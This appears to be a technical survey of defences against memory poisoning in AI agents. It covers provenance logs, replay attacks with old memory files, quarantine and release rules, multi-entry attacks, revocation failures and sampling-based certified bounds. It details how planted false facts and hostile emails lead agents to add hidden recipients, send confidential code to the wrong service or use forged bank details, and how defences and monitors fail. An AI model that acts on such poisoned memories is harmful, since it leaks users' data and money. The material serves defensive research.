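| Detection of unusual entries | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signatures | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Always repeat the step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

Signatures made no difference, as expected when the attacker controls a plugin that can sign. PoEM's zeros also follow largely from its design, because the harness overrides every skip that the log doesn't support. PoEM also hardly ever interfered with legitimate work, which is more informative. The models are old, but the check doesn't depend on their judgment, so newer models should do no worse.

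The researchers also attacked PoEM directly. They tried to forge a log record without the key, to reuse a check the agent had run on a different subject, and to claim that a source was exempt from checking. All three attempts failed. A simpler version that tested only whether the check had ever run accepted the forged record and the reused check.

The protection covers only decisions that the developer has connected to the log. A record of a past check also stays valid indefinitely unless the developer adds an expiry date, so it can become outdated if the source changes. PoEM can't help with the Wi-Fi note, because the note makes a claim about the office, not about something the agent did. But the log is a fairly small addition for an agent that has to get confirmation before a payment or validate data before saving it. With 1,000 records, a check took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with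 1.2 seconds for a model call.

An attacker gains little by restoring an older copy of this log, because the agent merely repeats the completed steps that the older copy is missing. Restoring an older copy of the memory itself can do much more damage.

### Old memory with valid signatures

In a replay attack, someone presents old but genuine data as if it were current. *ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses an outside service to review its code. The agent's memory file lists that service as approved. The company later withdraws approval for confidential code and updates the file to name an internal service instead. An attacker with access to the disk stops the agent, restores the earlier version of the file and lets the agent resume. When asked to submit confidential code for review, the agent sends it to the outside service.

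The restored file contains nothing malicious, and the company did write it. Every signature in it is still valid, because a signature doesn't expire when someone writes a newer version. A version number or a list of current entries doesn't help if the harness keeps it on the same disk, since the attacker can restore its old copy along with the old file. The provenance records revert too, so they will match the old memory.

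ElephantAgent keeps the latest approved hash of the agent's state in a ledger on other machines. Before each request, a guard program hashes the agent's current state, which includes its instructions, session history, protected notes and tool descriptions. It then fetches the approved hash from the ledger and continues only if the two match. The guard's query includes a fresh random number, and the ledger signs its response together with that number, so an attacker can't replay an old response. After the request, the guard records the new hash in the ledger before it saves the new state to disk. If the machine crashes between these two steps, the guard can determine whether the change went through.

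Jin and colleagues keep the whole sequence of hashes because they also use it for recovery, though a simple counter on another machine would also reveal an old state. The guard and the ledger run in protected hardware that even the machine's owner can't read or alter, and several copies of the ledger run at once.

The researchers tried the attack ten times on each system, using the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An unprotected agent sent the confidential code to the wrong service every time. So did agents using four of the five other defences tested, including MemLineage, and an agent using the fifth did so seven times. ElephantAgent blocked all ten attempts. The researchers used a third party's build of MemLineage, and Ouyang and Hou did not design it to defend against someone who can tamper directly with stored files, but the result does confirm that signed entries and a lineage graph leave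 this gap.

Another 140 attempts, aimed at the guard, the ledger and the stored files, also failed. Coding tasks took 2% to 7% longer. The main burden is probably operational. An operator needs the protected hardware, a user has to approve each edit made outside the agent, and the agent stops if it can't reach the ledger.

ElephantAgent also can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. When a hostile notice entered through an ordinary tool result, the guard recorded the resulting state as legitimate in all ten trials. The false Wi-Fi note would enter the ledger the same way. The ledger shows that the memory is the latest version and came from the agent's normal work, but not whether its contents should be believed.

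### What current products record

ChatGPT now shows users some provenance information. OpenAI's original announcement of the memory feature, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, said that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". Today a "Sources" list may appear below a response that used personal context. According to OpenAI, the list can name a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or a connected email, and users can often open the item. Some plans also offer a version history for saved memories.

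The list is helpful but incomplete. OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor behind a response. The list also disappears when someone shares the conversation through a link. The separate memory summary leaves out some details too, including details from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Even a complete list might go back only one step. If the Wi-Fi claim came from a web page that ChatGPT read during an earlier chat, the list could name that chat, and the user would have to find the page in it.

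According to Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?*, Claude's consumer app saves memory as individual topics during a chat and gives each project its own memory space. Separate topics are easier to review than one long summary, and keeping each project's memory separate at least narrows down where a claim could have come from.

Developers get a more detailed record on Anthropic's platform for building agents. Each change to a memory creates a permanent version, which Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes as an audit trail. The platform also records whether a user, a service account, an API key or a session made the change, according to Anthropic's developer reference. For the Wi-Fi note, the record would probably identify the session in which the agent saved it. The operator would still need that session's log to find the page, so it makes sense to keep the logs for as long as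 the memories.

The open-source agent OpenClaw applies its "untrusted" mark to a whole memory file, so the mark doesn't distinguish a line the user dictated from one that came from a website.

Open-source memory stores differ in how well they keep a memory's source. Munirathinam's memorywire, a common format for several of them, has an optional source field. SQLite and PostgreSQL databases can hold it in a separate column, while mem0 stores it in general metadata, Letta in a list of tags, and Cognee in encoded data. The format has no standard field for parent entries. A developer could put them in the free-form metadata, but the Letta and Cognee connections may lose part of it. These connections also lose the separate user identifier, so the record of whose memory it was may not survive a move between stores. In all these stores, the source is whatever the program writing the entry puts there.

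### Summaries and messages between agents

Nobody has yet found a reliable way to track provenance through free text. A program that copies a value between database columns can copy its source too, but when a language model turns ten notes into a paragraph, there is no exact record of which note led to which words. A note may even have changed the paragraph's emphasis without contributing any words.

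The cautious approach treats everything the model could read as a parent, but low-trust labels then spread quickly. If 5% of entries are untrusted and each summary draws on ten entries at random, about 40% of summaries will include at least one untrusted entry (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the agent then combines ten such summaries with no entries in common, the result will almost certainly be untrusted (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%). A label that applies to nearly everything doesn't help anyone decide what to trust, and users will probably turn off a gate that keeps refusing their requests.

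Estimating each parent's influence avoids this, but it can lose the label of a source that did matter. Ouyang and Hou worked through a case where a judge gives the first rewrite a weight of 0.9 and each later one 70% of the weight before. After five rewrites, the last weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the chain breaks there. The result is then worse than a merely uncertain label, because MemLineage by default treats an entry with no strong parent as fully trusted. (The weights in this example are assumed, so how quickly a real judge would lose track is unknown.)

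An attacker could cause this deliberately by mixing a false claim with enough trusted material to keep the claim's weight low. The label also disappears if the agent writes an entry without declaring its parents and the harness hasn't recorded a retrieval just before. In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, stricter settings close these gaps. One setting blocks any sensitive action based on a memory without parents. But a reminder the user dictated directly has no parents either, so the setting also blocks sensitive actions based on that reminder unless the user confirms it again.

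For now, the safest course for an operator is probably to store each claim from outside as a separate entry with its own source, and to leave these entries out of merged summaries. This uses more space and makes memory less convenient. It also doesn't cover compaction in the middle of a session, which condenses trusted and untrusted text together.

Tracking sources is harder when agents pass information to each other. MemLineage keeps its log on a single machine, and sharing it would require several machines to agree on one history, which Ouyang and Hou haven't tested. They treat messages from agents on machines outside the operator's control as external. This is safe, but it gives a carefully sourced report the same label as an anonymous web page. Accepting the other agent's labels instead means trusting its harness, its keys and its definition of "trusted", because a signature on the message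 shows only which agent sent it.

The same thing can happen inside one product. A main agent may send a helper to find out why the Wi-Fi keeps dropping. The helper reads the false page and replies with two sentences of advice that don't mention the page. If the main agent saves that reply under the helper's name, the entry will have a known writer, a valid signature and a high trust label, but its record won't include the web page.

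## Holding doubtful memories in quarantine

When a helper agent gives advice without naming the web page behind it, the main agent can't tell whether the advice is safe to keep. Deleting it could lose a correct answer or evidence of an attack. With quarantine, the harness stores the entry but keeps it from the agent until someone clears it. An operator needs rules for both admitting entries to quarantine and releasing them. Researchers have studied release much less than admission, even though a careless release lets the agent use an entry that should have stayed in quarantine.

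### Four choices for each new entry

| Decision | What the agent can do with the entry | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Use it like any other memory | The user says the Wi-Fi drops every afternoon | Trusted people make mistakes too |
| Store with limited authority | Mention it with its source, but not take an address, recipient or setting from it | A news site reports that a supplier is moving offices | The user may still act on it |
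| Hold | Nothing until release | An email gives new bank details for a supplier | True updates arrive late |
| Reject | Nothing | A web page asks the agent to copy all mail to a stranger | A wrongly rejected fact is lost |

The false Wi-Fi policy shows why limited authority isn't always enough. An agent that can't use the sign-in address itself could still mention it to the user, who would then type in the password. It's safer to hold an entry in quarantine if it could do harm through the user.

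Text can also influence a model that has other instructions. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, planted in OpenClaw's memory a writing convention that called for a short review of risks in each document. The agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks. When the researchers added a stored policy against unrequested additions, the agent still followed the convention in 4 of 30.

A hold avoids this problem only if the text stays out of the context altogether. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a strict version in which the model that plans the agent's actions can read only trusted entries. For everything else, it receives an opaque handle, which refers to the content without revealing it. An empty search and a failed one return the same handle, so the reply reveals nothing about untrusted memory to the planning model.

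### Scoring an entry before the agent saves it

*When Agents Remember Too Much* tested an attack and a defence on agents that handle email and calendars. The researchers wrote 16 attack scenarios and ran them on five memory systems with four models. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the planted memories, and a later harmless request triggered the harmful behaviour about 60% of the time.

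The defence, AM-Sentry, has three levels of strictness. The loosest only asks a model whether an entry will be useful. At the middle level, a model gives each entry four scores between 0 and 1, for its usefulness *u*, the reliability of its information *r*, its type *t* and its origin *o*. Ordinary code then calculates two totals:

U = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

V = *t* × (1 − *o*)

AM-Sentry admits an entry if its overall value, U, is above 0.4 and its danger, V, is below 0.6. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1.0 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

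An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a danger score of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, and AM-Sentry rejects it. A workflow from the same email scores 0.56 and just passes. A fact scores 0 whatever its source, so the danger test can't stop the false Wi-Fi policy. The value test wouldn't stop it either if the model considered the policy essential, since 0.6 × 1.0 is already above 0.4.

This gap is serious. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), another proposal for protecting memory, points out that poisoning usually plants a fact or a preference instead of a command. In tests with politely worded attacks, the middle level still admitted 70% to 84% of the planted memories on Gemini 2.5 Flash and at least 71% on GPT-5.4-mini.

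The strictest level did far better. A model fills in a seven-item checklist, and AM-Sentry rejects any entry that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour. A second model then looks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first. On average, 15% of attacks got into memory on the three larger models, but 77% did on the small Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the format. Another screen checks each memory again when the agent retrieves it. With both in place, the average end-to-end success rate of attacks was below 12% on the larger models and 20% on Llama.

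In a simulated working week with one of the memory systems, the strictest level or the retrieval screen lowered the match between the agent's answers and the reference answers by only 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers chose the weights by intuition and didn't test attackers who knew the checklist. AM-Sentry only admits or rejects entries, so nobody can recover a useful one that it rejected.

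The Forcepoint risk score described earlier can lead to a hold. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, explains how the points add up:

| Signal | Points added |
|---|---|
| Wording meant to shape future behaviour | 30 |
| A domain, contact or supplier new to the organisation | 30 |
| A contradiction with existing memory | 40, and a hold until the user confirms |
| A change to a sensitive subject, such as banking or security contacts | 20 |

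The source's reputation also counts, though Faizan gives no points for it. Depending on the score, the system may reject the entry, quarantine it, ask the user about it or mark it as untrusted.

A supplier's new bank details would get at least 60 points, whether or not the change is honest, because they contradict the old ones and concern banking. The score is useful for choosing which entries to ask about, but it doesn't show whether they're true. The contradiction rule also favours whichever claim arrived first. If the agent has already stored a false address, the system will quarantine the correct one.

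Forcepoint has published no detection rates. Its demonstration code, which isn't meant for real use, shows how easily such rules can flag harmless entries. The code adds 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed an entry and another 25 if the entry contains one of several common words, including "booking". It treats 50 points as risky, so it would flag an ordinary unconfirmed note about a hotel booking.

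### Releasing an entry by a fixed rule

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, leave the release decision to ordinary code. Their design, typed promotion, has a candidate store and a trusted store. Summaries, tool outputs and the agent's own notes can enter only the candidate store, which the harness never loads automatically. The harness moves a candidate *c* to the trusted store only if it meets five conditions:

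promote(*c*) = schema(*c*) ∧ source(*c*) ∧ scope(*c*) ∧ authority(*c*) ≤ A ∧ lifetime(*c*) ≤ T

The symbol ∧ means "and". The entry must fit a schema, a fixed form with named fields. Its source and scope must be on the permitted lists, and its authority and lifetime must stay below set limits. The agent's model can propose an entry but can't approve one, so an attacker can't get an entry approved just by convincing the model that hostile text is trustworthy.

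The schema excludes free-form instructions, tool permissions, commands and rules about outside communication. When the harness loads a trusted entry, it inserts only the approved fields, not the original wording. For example, a note that a meeting starts at three would fit in title and time fields, and any request hidden in the invitation would be left out.

False facts are harder to exclude. If the form has a field for the office's sign-in page, the attacker's address fits that field, and only the source condition can block it. That condition depends on accurate provenance, so an agent that drops the source when writing a summary also weakens the release rule.

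Zha and Wang tested typed promotion as part of a larger defence that also seals the agent's configuration files and restricts risky actions after the agent reads outside material. The whole defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated on one agent framework. They gave no success rates, so it's unclear how much typed promotion contributed, and they are withholding their figures on added delay until they finish disclosing the flaws to the affected developers. They acknowledge that fixed forms can express less than free text. For example, a user's preference for blunt feedback on drafts but gentler feedback on finished work may not fit any field.

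### Releasing an entry after comparison with trusted memory

ZoneClaw, by Ma and colleagues, divides OpenClaw's memory into three zones. The policy zone holds the user's rules, which the agent can't change. The trusted zone holds information that may guide actions, and the untrusted zone holds claims from outside and their sources. A model with a narrow task decides whether to release a memory from quarantine.

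Four roles, each with its own context and tools, share the work:

1. The Observer reads outside material and records claims in the untrusted zone, but can't take outward actions.
2. The Gatekeeper compares those claims with the policy and trusted zones, and only it can move a claim into the trusted zone.
3. The Planner breaks the user's request into steps without reading the untrusted zone.
4. The Executor carries out the steps, also without reading the untrusted zone.

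An attacker can fill the untrusted zone with claims but can't write the material that the Gatekeeper compares them with.

The researchers compared ZoneClaw with several other defences, including Watcher, a monitor that screens what the agent writes to memory. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran 30 trials for each of four attacks, half started by a user and half on a schedule. The table shows how many trials ended with the outcome the attacker wanted.

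| Effect of the planted memory | No defence | Watcher | ZoneClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a hidden recipient to emails | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Copies chat messages to another destination | 28 | 26 | 0 |
| Sends the agent to a wrong source named on a developer forum | 30 | 22 | 0 |
| Sends the agent to a wrong source named in a marketplace listing | 18 | 26 | 0 |

Watcher helped a lot with email but very little with chat. On the marketplace attack it did worse than no defence, though that may be partly chance. The planted text resembled an ordinary update, so a monitor that looks for suspicious writes has little to detect. Ma and colleagues had adapted Watcher to this task, so its own developers might get better results.

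ZoneClaw completed the user's task in 114 of these 120 trials. Across four models, attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials without a defence and in 6 of 480 with ZoneClaw. The attacker's claims nearly always stayed in the untrusted zone, so ZoneClaw provided this protection without refusing to store the claims. It also used fewer tokens than the other defences, but handing work between roles took extra time.

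A Gatekeeper that refused everything would get the same security results, so the researchers also tested whether the Gatekeeper released harmless claims. It released three harmless facts from emails in all 30 trials, and never released the attacker's instruction in another 30 trials.

The comparison with trusted memory was essential. Without it, the Gatekeeper released the attacker's claims in 21 of 30 trials for one class of attack and 25 of 30 for the other. Only 2 and 3 of those trials, respectively, ended in harm, because the later roles usually didn't act on the claims. A test that counted only final harm would have missed most of these releases.

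Ma and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew the design. One planted false evidence of approval, and the other split the harmful claim into innocent-looking pieces. Each made 15 attempts, and neither got anything released. In a separate test, repeating a claim over ten sessions didn't give it more authority.

The method probably works best on subjects that trusted memory already covers. If the trusted zone contains nothing about how staff sign in to the office network, it has nothing that the false Wi-Fi policy would contradict. All four attacks concerned message recipients or information sources, so the results don't show how the Gatekeeper would treat a false fact on a new subject. Also, only contexts and tool settings separate the roles, and an attacker who could run code on the machine could bypass that separation.

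### Releasing an entry on the user's word

A person may know things that no stored record contains, such as whether the supplier really changed banks. Munirathinam's proposed memorywire format has a review step for this. When an agent tries to save, forget or merge memories, the system shows a reviewer the difference between the current and proposed memory, and makes the change only after approval. The step works with any of the five memory stores that memorywire supports.

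The harness should record the user's approval directly, because a model's note that the user agreed is poor evidence. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what Hermes and another personal agent, OpenJarvis, stored after conversations in which the user never responded to some of the agent's proposals. Of the unanswered proposals the agents stored, they recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information or as facts about the user. A release rule that trusted the word "confirmed" in such notes would release nearly all of these proposals.

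The limits of an approval can disappear too. OpenJarvis kept the restriction for only 4% to 11% of stored proposals that applied to a limited situation. If a user accepts new bank details for one invoice, the agent could later use them for every payment. The harness can prevent this by storing the permitted use and an expiry date in separate fields that the model can't rewrite.

### Harmless entries that do damage together

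The methods above mostly judge one entry at a time. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,227 cases that includes attacks spread over several entries. In one example, an attacker mentions in one conversation that a company has two deployment environments, in another that the new one is faster, and in a third what its address is. None of these statements is a command. When someone later asks the agent to deploy software, it combines them and chooses the attacker's server.

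The benchmark also includes single harmful entries and dormant ones, which have no effect until a particular task comes up. The table shows how often the agent gave the response the attacker wanted, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | Single harmful entry | Several entries together | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
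| A model judges each entry before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Less weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stopped most single harmful entries but was much less effective against the other two kinds. A statement that the new environment is faster contradicts nothing, so there's no good reason to reject it. The combined defence worked best and lowered accuracy on clean tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

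An attack of this kind works only if the agent retrieves all the necessary pieces together. With checks before saving, 38.6% of these attacks got their pieces into memory but failed because the agent didn't retrieve all of them. When the agent did retrieve all the pieces, the attack still caused harm in 83.6% of cases.

Gao and colleagues measured how much two entries depend on each other by removing them from the context and comparing the agent's responses. If Δᵢ is the change in the response after removing entry *i*, and Δᵢⱼ is the change after removing both, the interaction is:

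Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Suppose the attack needs both entries and its full effect counts as 1. Removing either entry stops it, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the entries act separately, their effects add up and the interaction is 0. The average for these attacks was 0.176, which suggests that at least some of them depended on the combination. In those cases, holding one necessary entry stops the attack, provided the operator knows which entry to hold.

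Checking every combination of entries in advance isn't practical. A memory with 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. It makes more sense to examine the retrieved entries together just before use, because an agent that retrieves ten entries for a request has only that one group to check. Similarly, the release check should compare a held entry with those the agent is likely to retrieve alongside it.

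### What these checks cost when nobody is attacking

Nearly everything an agent stores is harmless, so a defence's drawbacks in ordinary use matter as much as its performance under attack. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured these drawbacks on five long conversations without attacks. Each run covered 750 turns and 255 questions, and Bhowmik ran every condition three times on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

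| Defence | Share of decisions that withheld something | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for known attack phrases | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance check | 0% | 0% |
| A model screens each turn before saving | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| A model judges each memory at retrieval | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| All four together | 0.4% before saving, 1.3% at retrieval | 4.5% |

No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy. The uncertainty ranged from ±2.4 to ±4.6 percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The zero loss measured for the provenance check isn't informative, because the conversations contain no record of origin and the check treated every turn as the user's.

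An earlier version of the study reported that the check at retrieval cost 4.4 points of accuracy. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from running the defended agent on a different model. With the same model throughout, the loss disappeared. An operator who compares an agent before and after adding a defence should therefore keep everything else the same.

Accuracy does not measure all the effects of the retrieval check. The check rejected only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but each question drew on ten memories, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a sample of 50 rejections, only 2 were justified by the memory's content. Another 26 removed something relevant to the question, and 3 of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

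The check judged each memory without the question or the conversation the memory came from, which probably explains many of these errors. It also repeated errors because it judged a memory again whenever a question brought it up. On average, it withheld each rejected memory 2.4 times. Bhowmik suggests supplying the missing context but hasn't tested this. Keeping a record of cleared entries, as with scans, would at least stop the repeated errors.

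### When retrieval ignores the hold

In many systems, a hold would be a status mark on an entry, which protects the agent only if retrieval respects the mark. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested the closely related case of revoked entries, which a system marks as no longer valid but keeps for its records. They gave five memory systems an old company policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question about the subject. One old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release.

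None of the systems enforced revocation in every case. When the change arrived as ordinary text, mem0, langmem and cognee never recorded that the old policy was invalid. Zep recorded it in six of nine scenarios but didn't pass the status on to the application. Graphiti recorded it in four of nine and made the status available, but its default search still returned the old policy.

The researchers also directly marked the old policies as revoked. With its default settings, mem0 then withheld them. With one setting changed, it returned the old policy every time and ranked it above the new one, as did Graphiti. Agents using Graphiti or the reconfigured mem0 took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials across nine models.

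| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Check on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that excludes revoked entries from the search | 0% |

The instruction did little because nothing in the context identified the outdated policy. The check on actions was only moderately effective, even though it had the text of the revoked policies. Quarantine needs the same kind of filter in the search itself, and the application has to apply it to every read.

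For systems that don't expose a status, Shen and colleagues built a guard that compares the retrieved entries and withholds the older of two that conflict. When mem0 had recorded no revocation, the guard prevented every unsafe action. On Zep, it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 of 810. It also withheld 22 of the 132 current entries in the tests where the change arrived as ordinary text.

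An earlier version of the guard relied on search results being in order of age. On one system without dates, it hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. If the revised guard can't determine which entry is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

An operator can test a hold in a few minutes by storing a harmless, distinctive statement, marking it as held and asking a question that would normally retrieve it. The operator should look for the statement in the text sent to the model, because the model might receive it without mentioning it in the reply. The test should cover every route into the context, including automatic loading, search and summaries, and the operator should repeat it after each software update.

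### Release rules, tired reviewers and mixed entries

Nobody has established how much evidence is enough to release an entry. A second source helps only if it's independent, and an attacker can easily publish two web pages. Time isn't good evidence either, because a dormant memory can look harmless for months. For a supplier's bank details, a phone call to a number the company already had is a reasonable standard. That would be too much work for a restaurant's opening hours, so the required evidence should probably depend on what the agent could do with the entry.

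Asking the user about everything soon stops working. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the users had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the action. These cases concern actions on files, but there's little reason to expect people to be more patient with prompts about memory.

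False alarms make this worse, because they can far outnumber real attacks, and a reviewer who keeps seeing them will probably start approving entries without checking them. An operator could instead leave most held entries alone until a task needs one. A user who is about to pay the supplier will understand a question about the new bank details and have a good reason to check them. The question should show the original source and what would change, because a summary by the agent may repeat the attacker's framing. Researchers haven't yet tested whether questions timed this way lead to better decisions.

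Some entries mix a true fact with a harmful instruction. A supplier's email might give its correct new phone number and also ask for a copy of every invoice to be sent to an outside address. Rejecting the whole entry loses the number, but releasing it lets the instruction through. A user who recognises the phone number may approve the entry without reading the rest carefully.

Typed promotion splits a mixed entry by copying only the permitted fields, but a model usually has to extract them, which exposes it to the hostile text. Some entries also can't be split cleanly. In the note "invoices go to the new accounts address", the same sentence is both the fact and the instruction.

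## Limiting a poisoned memory's influence with a proved bound

Some hostile entries will get past both scanning and quarantine, but an operator can still limit how much any one entry affects the agent's answers. Researchers can back this limit with a certificate, which is a proved upper bound on an attack's chance of success. A certificate is stronger than a measured success rate because it holds for every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Its value depends on whether real attacks fit those assumptions.

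### Hiding most of the input at random

The main technique comes from image recognition. Suppose an attacker can change a few pixels of a picture to make a program misclassify it. The defender makes many copies of the picture, hides most of the pixels in each at random, classifies every copy and takes a vote. The altered pixels are missing from most copies, so they can't affect most of the votes. If the defender knows a limit on how many pixels were altered, they can calculate the chance that those pixels sway the result, without finding them or knowing how they were changed.

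The same method can be used with memory entries instead of pixels. If an agent answers the same question several times, each time from a small random sample of its memories, one bad entry will be missing from most of the samples. This is useful against entries like the false Wi-Fi policy, which a scanner can't identify from the wording.

### How SMSR answers a question

SMSR, short for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval, applied this idea to agents in June 2026. It works in five steps:

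1. When the agent saves an entry, the harness signs it with a secret key.
2. When a question arrives, the harness ignores unsigned entries and fetches the *m* entries most similar to the question.
3. It picks *k* of these at random, and the model answers from that sample alone. The harness does this *n* times, with a fresh sample each time.
4. A judge, which is another call to a language model, labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither.
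5. The harness returns an answer that has the most common label.

The developers mostly used *m* = 20, *k* = 5 and *n* = 5. Ordinary retrieval gives the model the five best matches, so an attacker who words an entry to match the question closely gets it into the context every time. Under SMSR, the best match is no more likely to be in a sample than the twentieth.

Signing in SMSR mainly limits the number of bad entries, since an agent will still sign a false entry it has accepted as true. Without signing, someone with direct access to the database could add hundreds of bad entries, and no amount of sampling would help. In the developers' tests, signing cut the success rate of attacks using unsigned entries from 93–100% to zero, while a filter for suspicious wording and unusual text left it at 87–100%. Signing alone gave no protection against entries with valid signatures.

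The vote counts labels because counting identical wording fails badly. Suppose two of five samples contain a false spending limit. Both answers will give the same figure in much the same words, while the three clean runs may express their uncertainty in three different ways. The false answer is then the most common text with only two votes out of five. When the developers counted the same runs both ways in 15 scenarios, the attacker won 93.3% of the votes on wording and 13.3% of the votes on labels. (The second figure was lucky. Over 450 trials it settled at 37.8%.)

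### Deriving the bound

Suppose *t* of the *m* fetched entries are bad. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the chance that a sample contains no bad entry is:

*p* = C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

With one bad entry among 20 and samples of five, *p* is the chance that the bad entry is among the 15 left out, which is 15/20, or 75%.

The proof then makes a pessimistic assumption, that the model gives the attacker's answer whenever a bad entry is in the sample. The attacker needs a majority, which means at least three of the five runs. Since the samples are independent, the chance of this is:

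δ = C(5, 3)(1 − *p*)³*p*² + C(5, 4)(1 − *p*)⁴*p* + (1 − *p*)⁵

With *p* = 0.75, the three terms are 8.8%, 1.5% and 0.1%, for a total of 10.4%. The bound gets much worse with each extra bad entry:

| Bad entries among the 20 fetched | Clean samples | Bound on attack success | Entries to fetch for a bound of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 55% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 40% | 68.4% | 57 |

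Only the bad entries that the harness fetches for a given question matter, so a million clean memories give no protection if three bad ones match the question. The developers suggest limiting how many entries each user may write and rejecting near-copies. Both measures are sensible, but they suit a shared company system better than a personal assistant, where one hostile email could lead the agent to save three separate notes under its owner's name.

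Fetching 57 entries is easy for a computer, but few agents have 57 useful memories about one subject. Sampling also treats true entries like false ones. If only one of the 20 fetched entries contains the right answer, it too is missing from 75% of the samples, and it appears in a majority of the runs only 10.4% of the time. A company policy repeated in several documents will usually survive sampling, but a user's single note about a food allergy probably won't. Sunil and colleagues found that correct memories on the same subject protect an agent from poisoning, and SMSR depends on having many such memories.

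### What the trials measured

The developers simulated a company assistant that answers staff questions about policies such as spending limits, data retention and access rights. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both agent and judge. In each of 15 scenarios, an attacker had planted one signed entry with a false policy, and the developers ran each scenario 30 times.

| Set-up | Bound | Measured attack success | 95% confidence interval |
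|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fetched, 1 bad | 10.4% | 8.0% | 5.8–10.9% |
| 11 fetched, 1 bad | 41.5% | 37.8% | 33.4–42.3% |
| 11 fetched, 1 bad, reworded | 41.5% | 43.1% | 38.6–47.7% |
| 12 fetched, 2 bad, reworded | 81.2% | 83.1% | 79.4–86.3% |
| 13 fetched, 3 bad, reworded | 94.5% | 96.2% | 94.0–97.6% |

Without a defence, the same kinds of attack succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, though each rate comes from only 15 trials. The 8.0% result is a large improvement, and the developers got the same figure with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Small memories remain vulnerable, as the rows with 11 to 13 entries show, since one bad entry among 11 still succeeded more than a third of the time.

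All three tests with reworded entries came out slightly above the bound. Any one of these results could easily be chance, but three are a little suspicious for a worst-case limit. Mistakes by the judge or ties in the vote could explain them.

In a more realistic test, the attacker talked to the agent like any other user instead of planting entries, and the agent wrote and signed the false memory itself. The false memory was fetched in all 150 trials. Attack success fell from 65.3% without a defence to 5.3% with SMSR (95% confidence interval 2.7–10.2%). The undefended rate is lower in this test because the agent rejected the false claim as implausible in three of the 15 scenarios.

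Even when an attack fails, the user may not get the right answer. If most samples lack the relevant policy, the winning label may be "neither", and the user gets something like "I don't know". That's much better than a false sign-in address, but it might satisfy an attacker who only wants to make the assistant useless.

On questions without an attack, correct answers fell from 90% to 85%. The developers ran 80 such trials across four set-ups, presumably 20 for each, so the difference is probably a single question. The true loss could be zero or several times as large. The loss would depend mostly on how often only one memory entry contains the answer, which the 85% score suggests was uncommon in the test.

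SMSR also makes ten model calls for each question instead of one, five to answer and five to judge. Its developers estimate that this costs about a tenth of a cent at Haiku's prices, and the wait only about doubles if the runs happen in parallel. A tenfold increase would be much harder to accept for an expensive model working on a long task. The runs must also finish before the agent does anything irreversible, because a later vote can't recall an email that one of them has sent.

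### A theorem about filters that needs one more condition

The developers also argue that something like SMSR is necessary. Their first theorem is that no filter that examines only the retrieved entries, and not their provenance, can guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to it. Taken literally, this is false, because a filter that rejects every entry blocks every attack and doesn't examine provenance.

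The theorem needs a usefulness condition, which is that the filter must let through a reasonable share of genuine entries. With that condition, the argument is convincing. A note that the spending limit has risen to $50,000 could be a genuine update in one company and an attacker's identically worded forgery in another. A filter that reads only the words must treat both notes alike, so if it admits the genuine one 90% of the time, it also admits the false one 90% of the time. Sampling avoids this problem because it relies on a limit on the number of bad entries rather than on identifying them.

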